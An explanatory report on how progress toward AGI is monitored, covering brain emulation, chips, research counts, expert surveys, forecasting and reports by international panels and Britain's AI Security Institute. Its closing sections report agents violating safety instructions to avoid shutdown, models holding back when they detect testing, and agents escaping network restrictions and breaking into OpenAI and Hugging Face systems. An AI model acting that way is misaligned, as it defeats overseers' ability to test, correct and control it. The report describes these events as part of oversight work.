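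A Chinese team has already simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, with 47.8 trillion connections, on a cluster of 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The team had no wiring diagram, so it estimated the connections from brain scans divided into cubes 3 millimetres wide, each holding nearly two million neurons on average. The neurons were also highly simplified. A monitor would therefore be mistaken to raise an alarm over a news report that a computer had "simulated a human brain", even though the number of neurons was right.

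A better sign of progress would be a model built from one animal's wiring that correctly predicts neural activity not used to build it. Nobody expects to record every neuron in a living mammal's brain soon, so anyone who wants to emulate one will have to infer how neurons behave from their structure. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this problem unsolved and want researchers to tackle it first in worms, flies and fish. They expect that a successful mouse emulation would set off massive investment in human ones, and they estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Counting these people each year would cost little, and a sudden jump would show that a funder had changed their mind about the field.

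### Chips and the AI Index

Memory and the speed of the links between chips can matter more than processing speed, the usual measure of a chip. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons takes about 100 trillion operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single Nvidia Blackwell Ultra, a leading AI chip when they wrote in September 2025, is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes. The simulation therefore needs four to seven of these chips just for their memory, and the chips have to keep exchanging data. Large language models run across many chips for similar reasons. A monitor that recorded only operations per second would underrate an advance in memory or links, and could miss an advance in "neuromorphic" chips, whose circuits imitate neurons.

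The AI Index, which Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes every year, covers hardware more broadly. Its chapter *Research and Development* (2026) tracks the performance and efficiency of chips, the hardware behind notable AI models, the world's total computing capacity and the power capacity of data centres. These measures are useful because a company can withhold a paper much more easily than it can hide a data centre. But they don't measure what the chips are used for or how well. A company can use the same data centre to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and a better training method can achieve more on the same hardware.

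Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), the ninth edition, also has chapters on technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. None of its nine chapters is devoted to robotics or neuroscience. Its breadth makes it a good reference book, but it does not combine its figures into an estimate of how close AGI is, so readers have to decide which ones bear on that question.

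### Robots, minds and the OECD's scales

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports that factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024. A monitor can learn something about demand from this figure but very little about ability, because a machine that repeats one weld all day counts as much as one that could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tries to measure ability directly. Its AI Capability Indicators, published in June 2025 as a trial version, compare AI with people on nine scales: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, the fifth being full human ability. Experts in each area describe what a system can do at each level,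 compare these descriptions with published test results, and place the best current systems at the level the evidence supports. Where no suitable test exists, they use their own judgement.

In that first edition, AI reached level 2 for manipulation and robotic intelligence, and level 3 for language and vision. The OECD's experts placed robots one level behind language models, a smaller gap than daily experience of the two might suggest. Language was still two levels below the human level.

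The scales put very different abilities side by side in words that a minister can understand, but they are coarse. They have only five levels, so a field may improve for years without moving up a level. The step from 2 to 3 may also not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. The first ratings came out before GPT-5, so the OECD would have to repeat them often for them to serve as a warning.

Cognitive science is the hardest field to follow because its progress has no obvious unit of measurement. Some of its researchers build "cognitive architectures", computer models of how the parts of a mind fit together, such as ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University and Soar at the University of Michigan. They can show that such a model reproduces some feature of human memory or attention, but no common score exists for comparing it with a language model. The field's clearest contribution to monitoring so far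 has been its tests of human abilities, on which Hendrycks and colleagues based their AGI score. To find out whether the field is producing new designs for AI, a monitor has to read its papers or count its projects.

### Counting papers and patents

Counting papers is cheap and works for any field. An analyst chooses a database, uses keywords or a classifier to identify the field's papers, and counts them by year, often also by the countries where their authors work. Whittlestone and Clark favoured this method partly because AI researchers post so many papers on free preprint servers, whereas data on journal articles can be expensive. They also suggested comparing fields. For instance, if work on using AI for cyberattacks grew much faster than work on defence, a government could try to correct the balance.

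Keywords matter especially when monitoring for advances outside AI. For example, expansion microscopy is a promising way to map brains cheaply, by swelling the tissue until an ordinary light microscope can show its fine structure. A search for "artificial intelligence" would probably miss a breakthrough in this method, and a search for "brain emulation" might too.

A more serious weakness is that the counts cover only what researchers choose to publish. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers a year, 300 of them from companies. The next year everyone does 20% more work, but the companies stop publishing. The count falls by 16%, to 840, even though the field grew by 20%. The missing papers are also likely to describe the most advanced work.

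AI research has become somewhat less open. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, its hardware and how the company had assembled its training data. Stanford's latest findings suggest that the problem affects most leading models. Industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), and MediaWell's *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) relays the finding that the most capable models are now among the least transparent. Publication counts are therefore a poor guide to progress in language models, though they are probably still a fair guide to brain mapping, where most of the work takes place in universities and public institutes.

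Patents fill only part of the gap. Patent offices usually publish an application about 18 months after filing, which is a long time in AI, and a company that wants to keep a method secret doesn't have to apply. Paper counts have also become harder to interpret. Language models now make papers much easier to write, so a rising total may partly reflect faster writing.

### Counting the projects that aim at AGI

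A census of projects shows who is trying to build AGI and doesn't require interpreting each paper. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), an American think tank, published the earliest one, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017). It repeated the census three years later in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020). Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum searched conference proceedings, the web, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity within three years. They recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, military connections and attention to safety, and whether it shared its code.

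The number of projects grew by about 3% between 2017 and 2020, from 70 to 72, as 13 stopped showing activity and 15 new ones started. The 2017 census had found only 45, but the 2020 team searched in more places and recounted 2017 with the better method. Comparing the original totals would put the growth at 60%.

Recounting earlier years tends to make growth look slower than it is, because the latest count tends to miss projects that are still secret. A project that began in secret in 2016 and launched its website in 2018 appears in the recount for 2017, but a project still secret in 2020 could not appear in the count for 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues call their count of 72 projects a lower bound, and they searched mainly in English.

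The survey also left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the method behind language models, unless they openly said they were trying to build AGI. This was meant to keep deep learning from swamping the results. It was a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but a survey that sorts projects by their stated goals can miss the group that makes the decisive advance. The 72 projects include DeepMind and OpenAI, but not Google Brain, some of whose researchers had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017.

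The counts are now six years old. Anyone repeating them would have to change the rule on deep learning, because so many companies now say they are pursuing AGI that the claim is no longer much evidence about a project. It would help to record each project's computing power and staff, and to publish the old count and the new one for the same year, as GCRI did.

### Finding the advances that unlock others

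A monitor with an index of hundreds of figures still has to decide which to watch. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) criticized existing trackers for making no systematic attempt to decide this, and proposed a way to do so. A "canary", named after the birds that gave coal miners early warning of bad air, is a milestone whose arrival makes many others easier to reach.

One method starts with experts naming milestones on the way to an event such as the arrival of AI that can do every human job. The group should include psychologists, philosophers and specialists in animal minds as well as computer scientists, and the questions should stick to what each person knows. A machine-learning researcher can say where the methods she uses every day fail, even though she is no authority on the route to AGI. A psychologist can say which human abilities machines seem to lack. The organisers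 turn these limitations into milestones and may then check the list with a larger survey.

Next, the experts draw arrows between the milestones. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. A study can define it more strictly to mean that B is impossible without A. Finally, the organisers look for the canaries, which are the milestones that underpin many others.

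Here is a made-up graph with six milestones. Chips with far more memory make it practical for an AI to keep its memories for months. Lasting memory helps an AI both learn a job while doing it and finish projects that take months. Learning on the job also helps with long projects, and it helps a robot cope in a home it has never seen. The robot also benefits from AI that can predict how objects move when pushed or dropped.

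| Milestone | Others that depend on it directly | Others that depend on it directly or indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with far more memory | 1 | 4 |
| AI that keeps memories for months | 2 | 3 |
| AI that learns a job while doing it | 2 | 2 |
| AI that predicts how objects move | 1 | 1 |
| AI that finishes months-long projects | 0 | 0 |
| Robot that copes in an unfamiliar home | 0 | 0 |

Chips rank highest if indirect links count, as milestones near the start of a graph usually do. But chip memory grows with almost every new generation, so this canary would give a warning all the time. Lasting memory is a better choice because three other milestones depend on it, two of them directly, today's models largely lack it, and a test can show when that changes.

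Removing a single arrow from the graph can change which canary is best. Suppose one expert objects that an AI could learn on the job without lasting memory, and the group deletes that arrow. Then only months-long projects depend on lasting memory, while two capabilities depend on learning on the job, so learning on the job becomes the better canary. Cremer and Whittlestone see value in such arguments because drawing a graph makes people state assumptions that a forecast alone would leave unstated. A monitor should therefore publish the disputed arrows along with the chosen canaries.

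It also matters how strictly the experts define an arrow. If months-long projects are impossible without lasting memory, then AI cannot be close to completing them while no system has it. If lasting memory merely helps, AI might become capable of such projects without it, and the canary would give no warning. Even a perfect graph gives no dates, and it contains only milestones that somebody thought of. Cremer and Whittlestone call the method a prototype, so it is better to treat it as a way to choose what to measure than as a working alarm.

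### Do the other fields still matter?

One could object that this is out of date because language models have improved so quickly that a rival route to AGI may have no time to catch up. What happened to the four largest projects in the 2020 census gives this objection some support. Two of them, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were attempts to model brains, and the other two were DeepMind and OpenAI. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, while DeepMind and OpenAI went on to build some of the world's leading language models. Brain emulation is also unlikely to produce a surprise next year, since researchers have mapped less than a millionth of a human brain.

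Those who think language models are insufficient reply that fast progress does not help if the approach cannot reach AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite several researchers, including Gary Marcus, who argue that deep learning has fundamental limits and that AGI needs other kinds of algorithm. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, similarly argues that language models learn mostly from text, which teaches them too little about the physical world. Some of these critics have alternatives to promote. LeCun has started a company to pursue his, and Pei Wang, another of the researchers cited, leads a rival AGI project called NARS. That doesn't make them wrong, but the evidence from the models so far is mixed. GPT-5's lack of lasting memory fits the critics' view, but its large gain over GPT-4 in on-the-spot reasoning does not. An ability that today's models lack may require a new idea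 from another field, or the next release may have it.

The objection is strongest against treating brain emulation as a separate route to AGI. It fails for chips, because language models depend on them. It also leaves out the help AI gives other fields. The newest AI tools for tracing neurons have cut some kinds of error at least tenfold, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so faster progress in AI could make a complete map of the mouse brain possible sooner. It would help less with recording living brains, where tissue scatters light and so sets a physical limit.

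Chips and data centres deserve attention every few months. A yearly review of robotics and neuroscience is probably enough, as long as the monitor decides beforehand what would justify a closer look, such as a fly emulation that passes an independent test or a robot that can do chores in homes it has never seen. If language models stall, as critics predict, a monitor that had followed nothing else would report that progress towards AGI had stopped, even if another field had just made the advance that was needed.

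## What do surveys of experts show?

Nobody can yet prove whether language models will reach AGI or stall first, so monitors also ask researchers what they expect. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, longer than anyone else. In 2016, respondents as a group gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at every task by 2061. That date has since moved to 2042.

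### How AI Impacts questions researchers

AI Impacts invites everyone it can contact who published in the previous year at six leading venues to take its survey: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR. Before 2023 it used only NeurIPS and ICML. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation describes the topic vaguely as "the future of AI progress", and the team pays participants and sends many reminders. About 15% of some 20,000 researchers replied in 2023. For the fourth wave, in December 2024, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and 10% replied. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

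A low response rate biases a survey if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had not opened the survey. AI Impacts answers that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few people can have left when they saw questions about risk. Respondents who had given little thought to the social effects of very capable AI also gave the same median probability of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as the other respondents. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people already preoccupied with AI risk, but it doesn't show what the 85% who didn't reply think.

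Respondents receive one of two question forms at random. Half name the number of years until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half state the chance that it will happen within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The two forms give inconsistent answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the raw 2023 data on machines that can do every task. With the first form, the median researcher gave 20 years for a 50% chance. With the second, the median chance was 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40 years. AI Impacts doesn't know which form is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight.

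To combine the forms, the team turns each person's three answers into a full curve that gives a probability for every future year. It uses the gamma distribution:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) · θ^k) · ∫₀ᵗ x^(k−1) e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives within t years, k controls the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. A computer picks the k and θ that bring the curve closest to the respondent's three answers. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve often misses one of the answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve showed 99.98%. Adamczewski tried more flexible curves and found that the combined result hardly changed.

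The last step is to average the curves year by year. If three researchers put the chance by 2040 at 90%, 40% and 5%, the combined chance is 45%. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Averaging the researchers' own dates would not work because a few enormous answers would distort the result. In 2023, the mean answer for how long it would take to reach an even chance that machines could do every job was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

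| Wave | Respondents | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported the 2022 task date as 2059, then moved it by a year after cleaning the data differently. It published the fourth wave, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026, and these newest figures reflect what researchers thought before GPT-5 existed.

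The task date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, then came forward by 13 years over the next year, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The larger pool of venues does not explain the change, because researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as the rest. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also asked about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. The dates for the 32 tasks in both surveys came forward by only one year on average. Most of these tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not come forward much. Still, part of the 13-year change may come from a shift in mood about AI in general rather than revised views of particular skills.

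### Every task and every job

The two right-hand columns of the table describe what looks like nearly the same event. AI Impacts defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" is the point at which the same is true of every occupation. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption, and both exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. In 2023 the dates were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor, even though an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job.

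The gap has been there since the first wave of the survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports that wave, gives a median of 100 years until there is a 50% chance of full automation of labor. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expect AI that can do everything better than people to go unused for generations (Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*). Probably few do, since randomly assigned groups answered the two questions and most respondents never had to reconcile the dates.

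Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they list some possible explanations. Only the task question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, so some people asked about jobs may have allowed for a war or a ban. The job question also follows questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name an occupation that will be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about a surgeon's work may find full automation harder to imagine. Respondents may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may overlook the instruction to ignore adoption. AI Impacts could test these explanations by giving random groups the job question without the list of occupations, or with the assumption about science added.

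A third estimate in the survey favours the earlier date. Researchers said how far their own area had advanced towards human level since they joined it. If an area had covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the rest would take another 20 at the same pace. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that the median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 for the task question and 93 for the job question. But each researcher considered only one area, and the slowest area could delay reaching human level in all of them.

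Adamczewski found that the media reported the task date far more widely than the job date. He prefers to merge them, and his combined estimate for the 2023 data gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He also replaced the mean of the curves with the median, so the job question is not the only reason his date is later than the task date. Merging is reasonable if both questions describe the same event in different words, but if respondents had two events in mind, 2073 is not an estimate for either. Publishing both dates is safer, and a newspaper with room for only one should at least say which question it came from.

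### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each wave, while the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel puts new questions to the same people every month. This makes it easier to tell whether answers shifted because people changed their minds or because different people responded. The panel started in 2025 with about 340 experts. The institute compares their answers with those of a sample of the American public and about 60 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

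In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, under a demanding definition: a system that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The experts' figures together imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their 50% date without that assumption is later than 2050. AI Impacts' date of 2042 is therefore not directly comparable with the panel's. Still, it is odd that AI Impacts got the earlier date for the harder milestone, which includes physical work. The choice of respondents and the wording seem to matter more here than the definition.

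Asking panelists to predict how their own panel will later judge AI progress avoids an argument about who decides whether AGI has arrived, but it can produce misleading figures. For example, Wladawsky-Berger relayed the claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the question asked what share of panelists would pick the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. If every expert expected 23 panelists in 100 to pick it, the answer would be 23% even though nobody thought it the most likely outcome. The institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out the error.

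The panel also forecasts METR's time horizon at the stricter standard of 80% success. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters expected the eight-hour mark in 2028, and the public expected it in 2037. If the 80% horizon doubled every 131 days, as METR's 50% horizon has since 2023, it would reach about 5.8 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours in March 2027. So all three groups expected progress to slow considerably. METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, near the end of the survey, so panelists who answered before then could not take it into account.

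### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and a permanent 50% earns 0.25. The formula rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

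One question in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and AI experts at 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is worst, the superforecasters' Brier score on this question was about 0.95 and the experts' was about 0.84. Both groups also thought it unlikely that models would score as high as they did on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The superforecasters put the chance at 9.3% and the experts at 21.4%.

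One bad score proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Several misses in the same direction are more worrying, but they are not independent, because a single surprise about AI's mathematical ability would make both the Olympiad and MATH forecasts wrong. By 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did, with AI completing eight-hour tasks two years sooner.

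Long-range forecasts of AGI can't be scored yet because the outcome isn't known, and checking them early helps little. The 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of machines that can do every task by 2027. If 2027 passes without them, that forecast's squared error will be 0.01, and a sceptic's forecast of 1% will have an error of 0.0001. Both scores are excellent, but they don't show who is right about 2050. Even then, there will be only one outcome to score, and people may dispute whether it counts as AGI. Accuracy on short-range questions is a useful substitute, but people who predict next year's benchmark scores well may have no special insight into the next 25 years.

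Forecasting platforms collect predictions from anyone who wants to take part. Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a running estimate and publishes its past accuracy, while traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket buy shares that pay out if an event happens. Forecasts on these platforms change within hours of news, whereas AI Impacts took 21 months to publish the fourth wave of its survey. The platforms' questions have detailed rules for settling the outcome, and the forecast date depends on those rules. Metaculus has an easier AGI question, based on language, exam and video-game tests, and a harder one that includes assembling a model car, which its users expect to be met years later. Market prices can also understate the probability of distant events. If money earns 4% a year elsewhere, a share with a 50% chance of paying one dollar in 20 years is worth only about 23 cents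 today, so reading the price as a probability would make AGI seem about half as likely as traders think it is. Participants on these platforms are self-selected, so their forecasts can't show what researchers as a profession believe.

### Would scaling current methods be enough?

When AGI will arrive and how it will be built are separate questions. In 2025 a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people, about two thirds of them academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. About 76% called this unlikely or very unlikely. Many journalists interpreted the result as a judgment on the AI companies' strategy.

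Models have improved a great deal since then. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5 is almost as large as GPT-5's over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is evidence against a plateau, but most respondents had not predicted one. They doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI, and high benchmark scores don't settle that question. Those approaches have also changed, as companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning and on letting models reason at length before they answer. One researcher might call this more scaling and another a new method, so they could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the survey's majority was right.

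A newer poll suggests that the doubts persist. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% considered current methods sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. The sample is small and the question differs from the AAAI's, so the fall from 76% to 52% does not establish a trend. Some researchers who thought a breakthrough was needed still expected AGI soon or believed it already existed. Since 54 said AGI needed a breakthrough and 68 said it already existed or would arrive within five years, at least 19 must have given both answers.

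### Change, spread and disagreement

AI Impacts has kept its wording almost identical, so changes between waves are more reliable than any single date. If the job question biases answers toward later dates, it does so in every wave. Since 2022 both dates have moved earlier, the task date by 18 years and the job date by 66. Portfolio reports that researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

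A median doesn't always show how far apart the answers are. On that same risk question, a quarter of researchers said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is a fair warning against quoting 10% as the experts' view, but the disagreement is useful to a government, which has reason to prepare for more than one outcome. Adamczewski found that researchers' estimates of the chance of full automation of labor by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of about 50% would describe hardly anyone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040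 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

Forecasts also differ between groups. The LEAP experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. Across all the panel's questions, the public expected less progress than the experts 71% of the time. The heads of the leading AI companies expect faster progress than either group, predicting human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but those in academia were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

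Company researchers have better evidence because they see unreleased models, but many also own shares, which gives them a reason to be optimistic. Interviews can't separate these two influences. Both matter when interpreting the AI Impacts dates, because AI Impacts draws its sample from venues where the leading companies now publish less. The fourth wave of its survey probably includes too few of their researchers, and including more of them might well have produced a date earlier than 2042.

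## How do governments and international panels report on AI progress?

Surveys show what researchers expect, but officials also need to know how well the evidence supports those expectations. Many governments rely on expert panels to read and summarise the research, such as the panel that writes the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests the models directly.

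### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, the countries attending the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for a shared review of the science on general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can handle many kinds of task. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, has led the review since then. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026. Over 100 experts contributed, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

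The advisers give "technical feedback only", and the independent experts under Bengio have full discretion over the text, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). Australia's adviser was Liming Zhu of the national science agency, CSIRO (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025). Zhu could have argued against a finding but not removed it. Britain has a different kind of influence, because it commissioned the report and houses the secretariat in its own AI Security Institute (IISD, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*).

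A government can also withhold its support. The advisory panel had members from 30 countries in November 2025, but only 29 countries backed the second edition, published in February. The United States had taken part in the first edition but did not back the second. The experts could publish without its support, but most of the leading AI companies are American, and their government can now say it never endorsed the conclusions.

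Bengio and his colleagues make no policy recommendations. They describe three possibilities for AI progress up to 2030. It could slow or level off, perhaps because developers run short of data or electricity, it could continue at its recent pace, or it could speed up dramatically if AI systems begin to accelerate AI research. They call all three plausible and don't say which is most probable. The forecast can hardly turn out wrong, because almost any outcome would fit one of these descriptions. It is still useful to planners because it means that a large group of experts who had read the same evidence could not rule out a dramatic acceleration.

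A yearly report can be out of date by the time it is published. The first edition covered evidence up to 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on some hard tests of reasoning and programming, and Bengio had to add a separate note before the report was published in January 2025. The team has since started issuing shorter "Key Updates" between editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities, and the second, in November, covered technical safeguards and risk management.

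### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Under the resolution, the panel is to publish a yearly summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and may issue shorter briefs on particular themes. Its work excludes military uses of AI. More than 2,600 people applied to join. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 of them, and in February 2026 the Assembly appointed them for three years by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against and called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

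The members serve as individuals, not as government representatives, so the panel has two American members even though the United States voted against it. They come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. American opposition matters even though the vote was lopsided, because American institutions produced 59 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to figures cited in the panel's preliminary report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

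The panel first met in March 2026 and published that preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It found that AI's capabilities were still improving quickly, and possibly faster than before. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel judged the overall trend using METR's time horizon and Epoch's index, so its conclusion shares the weaknesses of both.

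Its account of where AI is heading is much vaguer. In the short term, the panel expects larger models, wider use of models that reason before they answer, and early agents that do real work. Much of this was already happening in July. In the medium term, it expects coordinated networks of agents, AI combined with robotics, and "world models" that learn enough about cause and effect to simulate possible futures. In the long term, it expects self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". The panel gives no year or probability for any of these stages, so a government could not learn from the report how close AGI is. It mentions AGI only in passing, as one of the labels people have used for AI.

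The findings on safeguards are more definite. No scientific method can guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and in laboratory tests some have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models may recognise that they are being tested and hold back, so reassuring results are harder to trust. Companies set their own danger thresholds without outside verification, and government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary pledges, and found that governments and companies rarely measure whether these instruments work.

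Much of the UN panel's report agrees with the International AI Safety Report, but the two are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from separate sources. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel also cites the Safety Report's February edition for several central claims, including that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill.

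The next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was a brief on a single event. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that were meant to be separate, and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September, drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR. It concluded that halting these agents does not show that people could control more capable ones. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control and made no recommendations, though it described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle similar risks.

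The brief shows that the panel can respond to an event within about two months, though it did so by publishing an "advance unedited version" that it expects to revise. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) announced in July that its first comprehensive report is due in 2027. Governments will next meet to discuss the panel's findings in New York in May (Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures*). Members promise not to take instructions from governments, but *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports links between the panel and funders of AI companies.

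### Britain's direct tests

A panel that reviews research depends on others to conduct and publish it. The AI Security Institute runs its own tests, and has evaluated more than 30 leading models since November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It published its first public overview on 18 December 2025. The overview covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and AI's influence on people, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

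The best models completed about half of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. The length of the cyber tasks they could complete alone, measured by how long the tasks take a human, was doubling about every eight months. Safeguards had also improved. The institute's testers still found ways around them in every system they tried, but with some newer models this took several hours instead of a few minutes.

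techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out that the institute published mostly combined results to show broad trends. Readers can see that models are getting better at hacking, but often can't tell which company's models produced which results. Combining results makes companies' cooperation easier to get, though outsiders then have more trouble checking the findings. The government has another reason for caution, because publishing a complete test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon could help someone make one.

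Some results for individual models become public. In 2026 the AI Security Institute published its cyber evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish. The institute also reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling faster than before and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends, so the eight-month doubling time in the trends report was out of date within about five months.

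### What the AI panels took from the climate panel

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Its authors do no new research for their assessments. They send a first draft to outside experts and a second draft to experts and governments, and they must answer every comment, of which there were about 78,000 for the 2021 physical science volume. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line and by consensus, while scientists check that each sentence still fits the underlying chapters.

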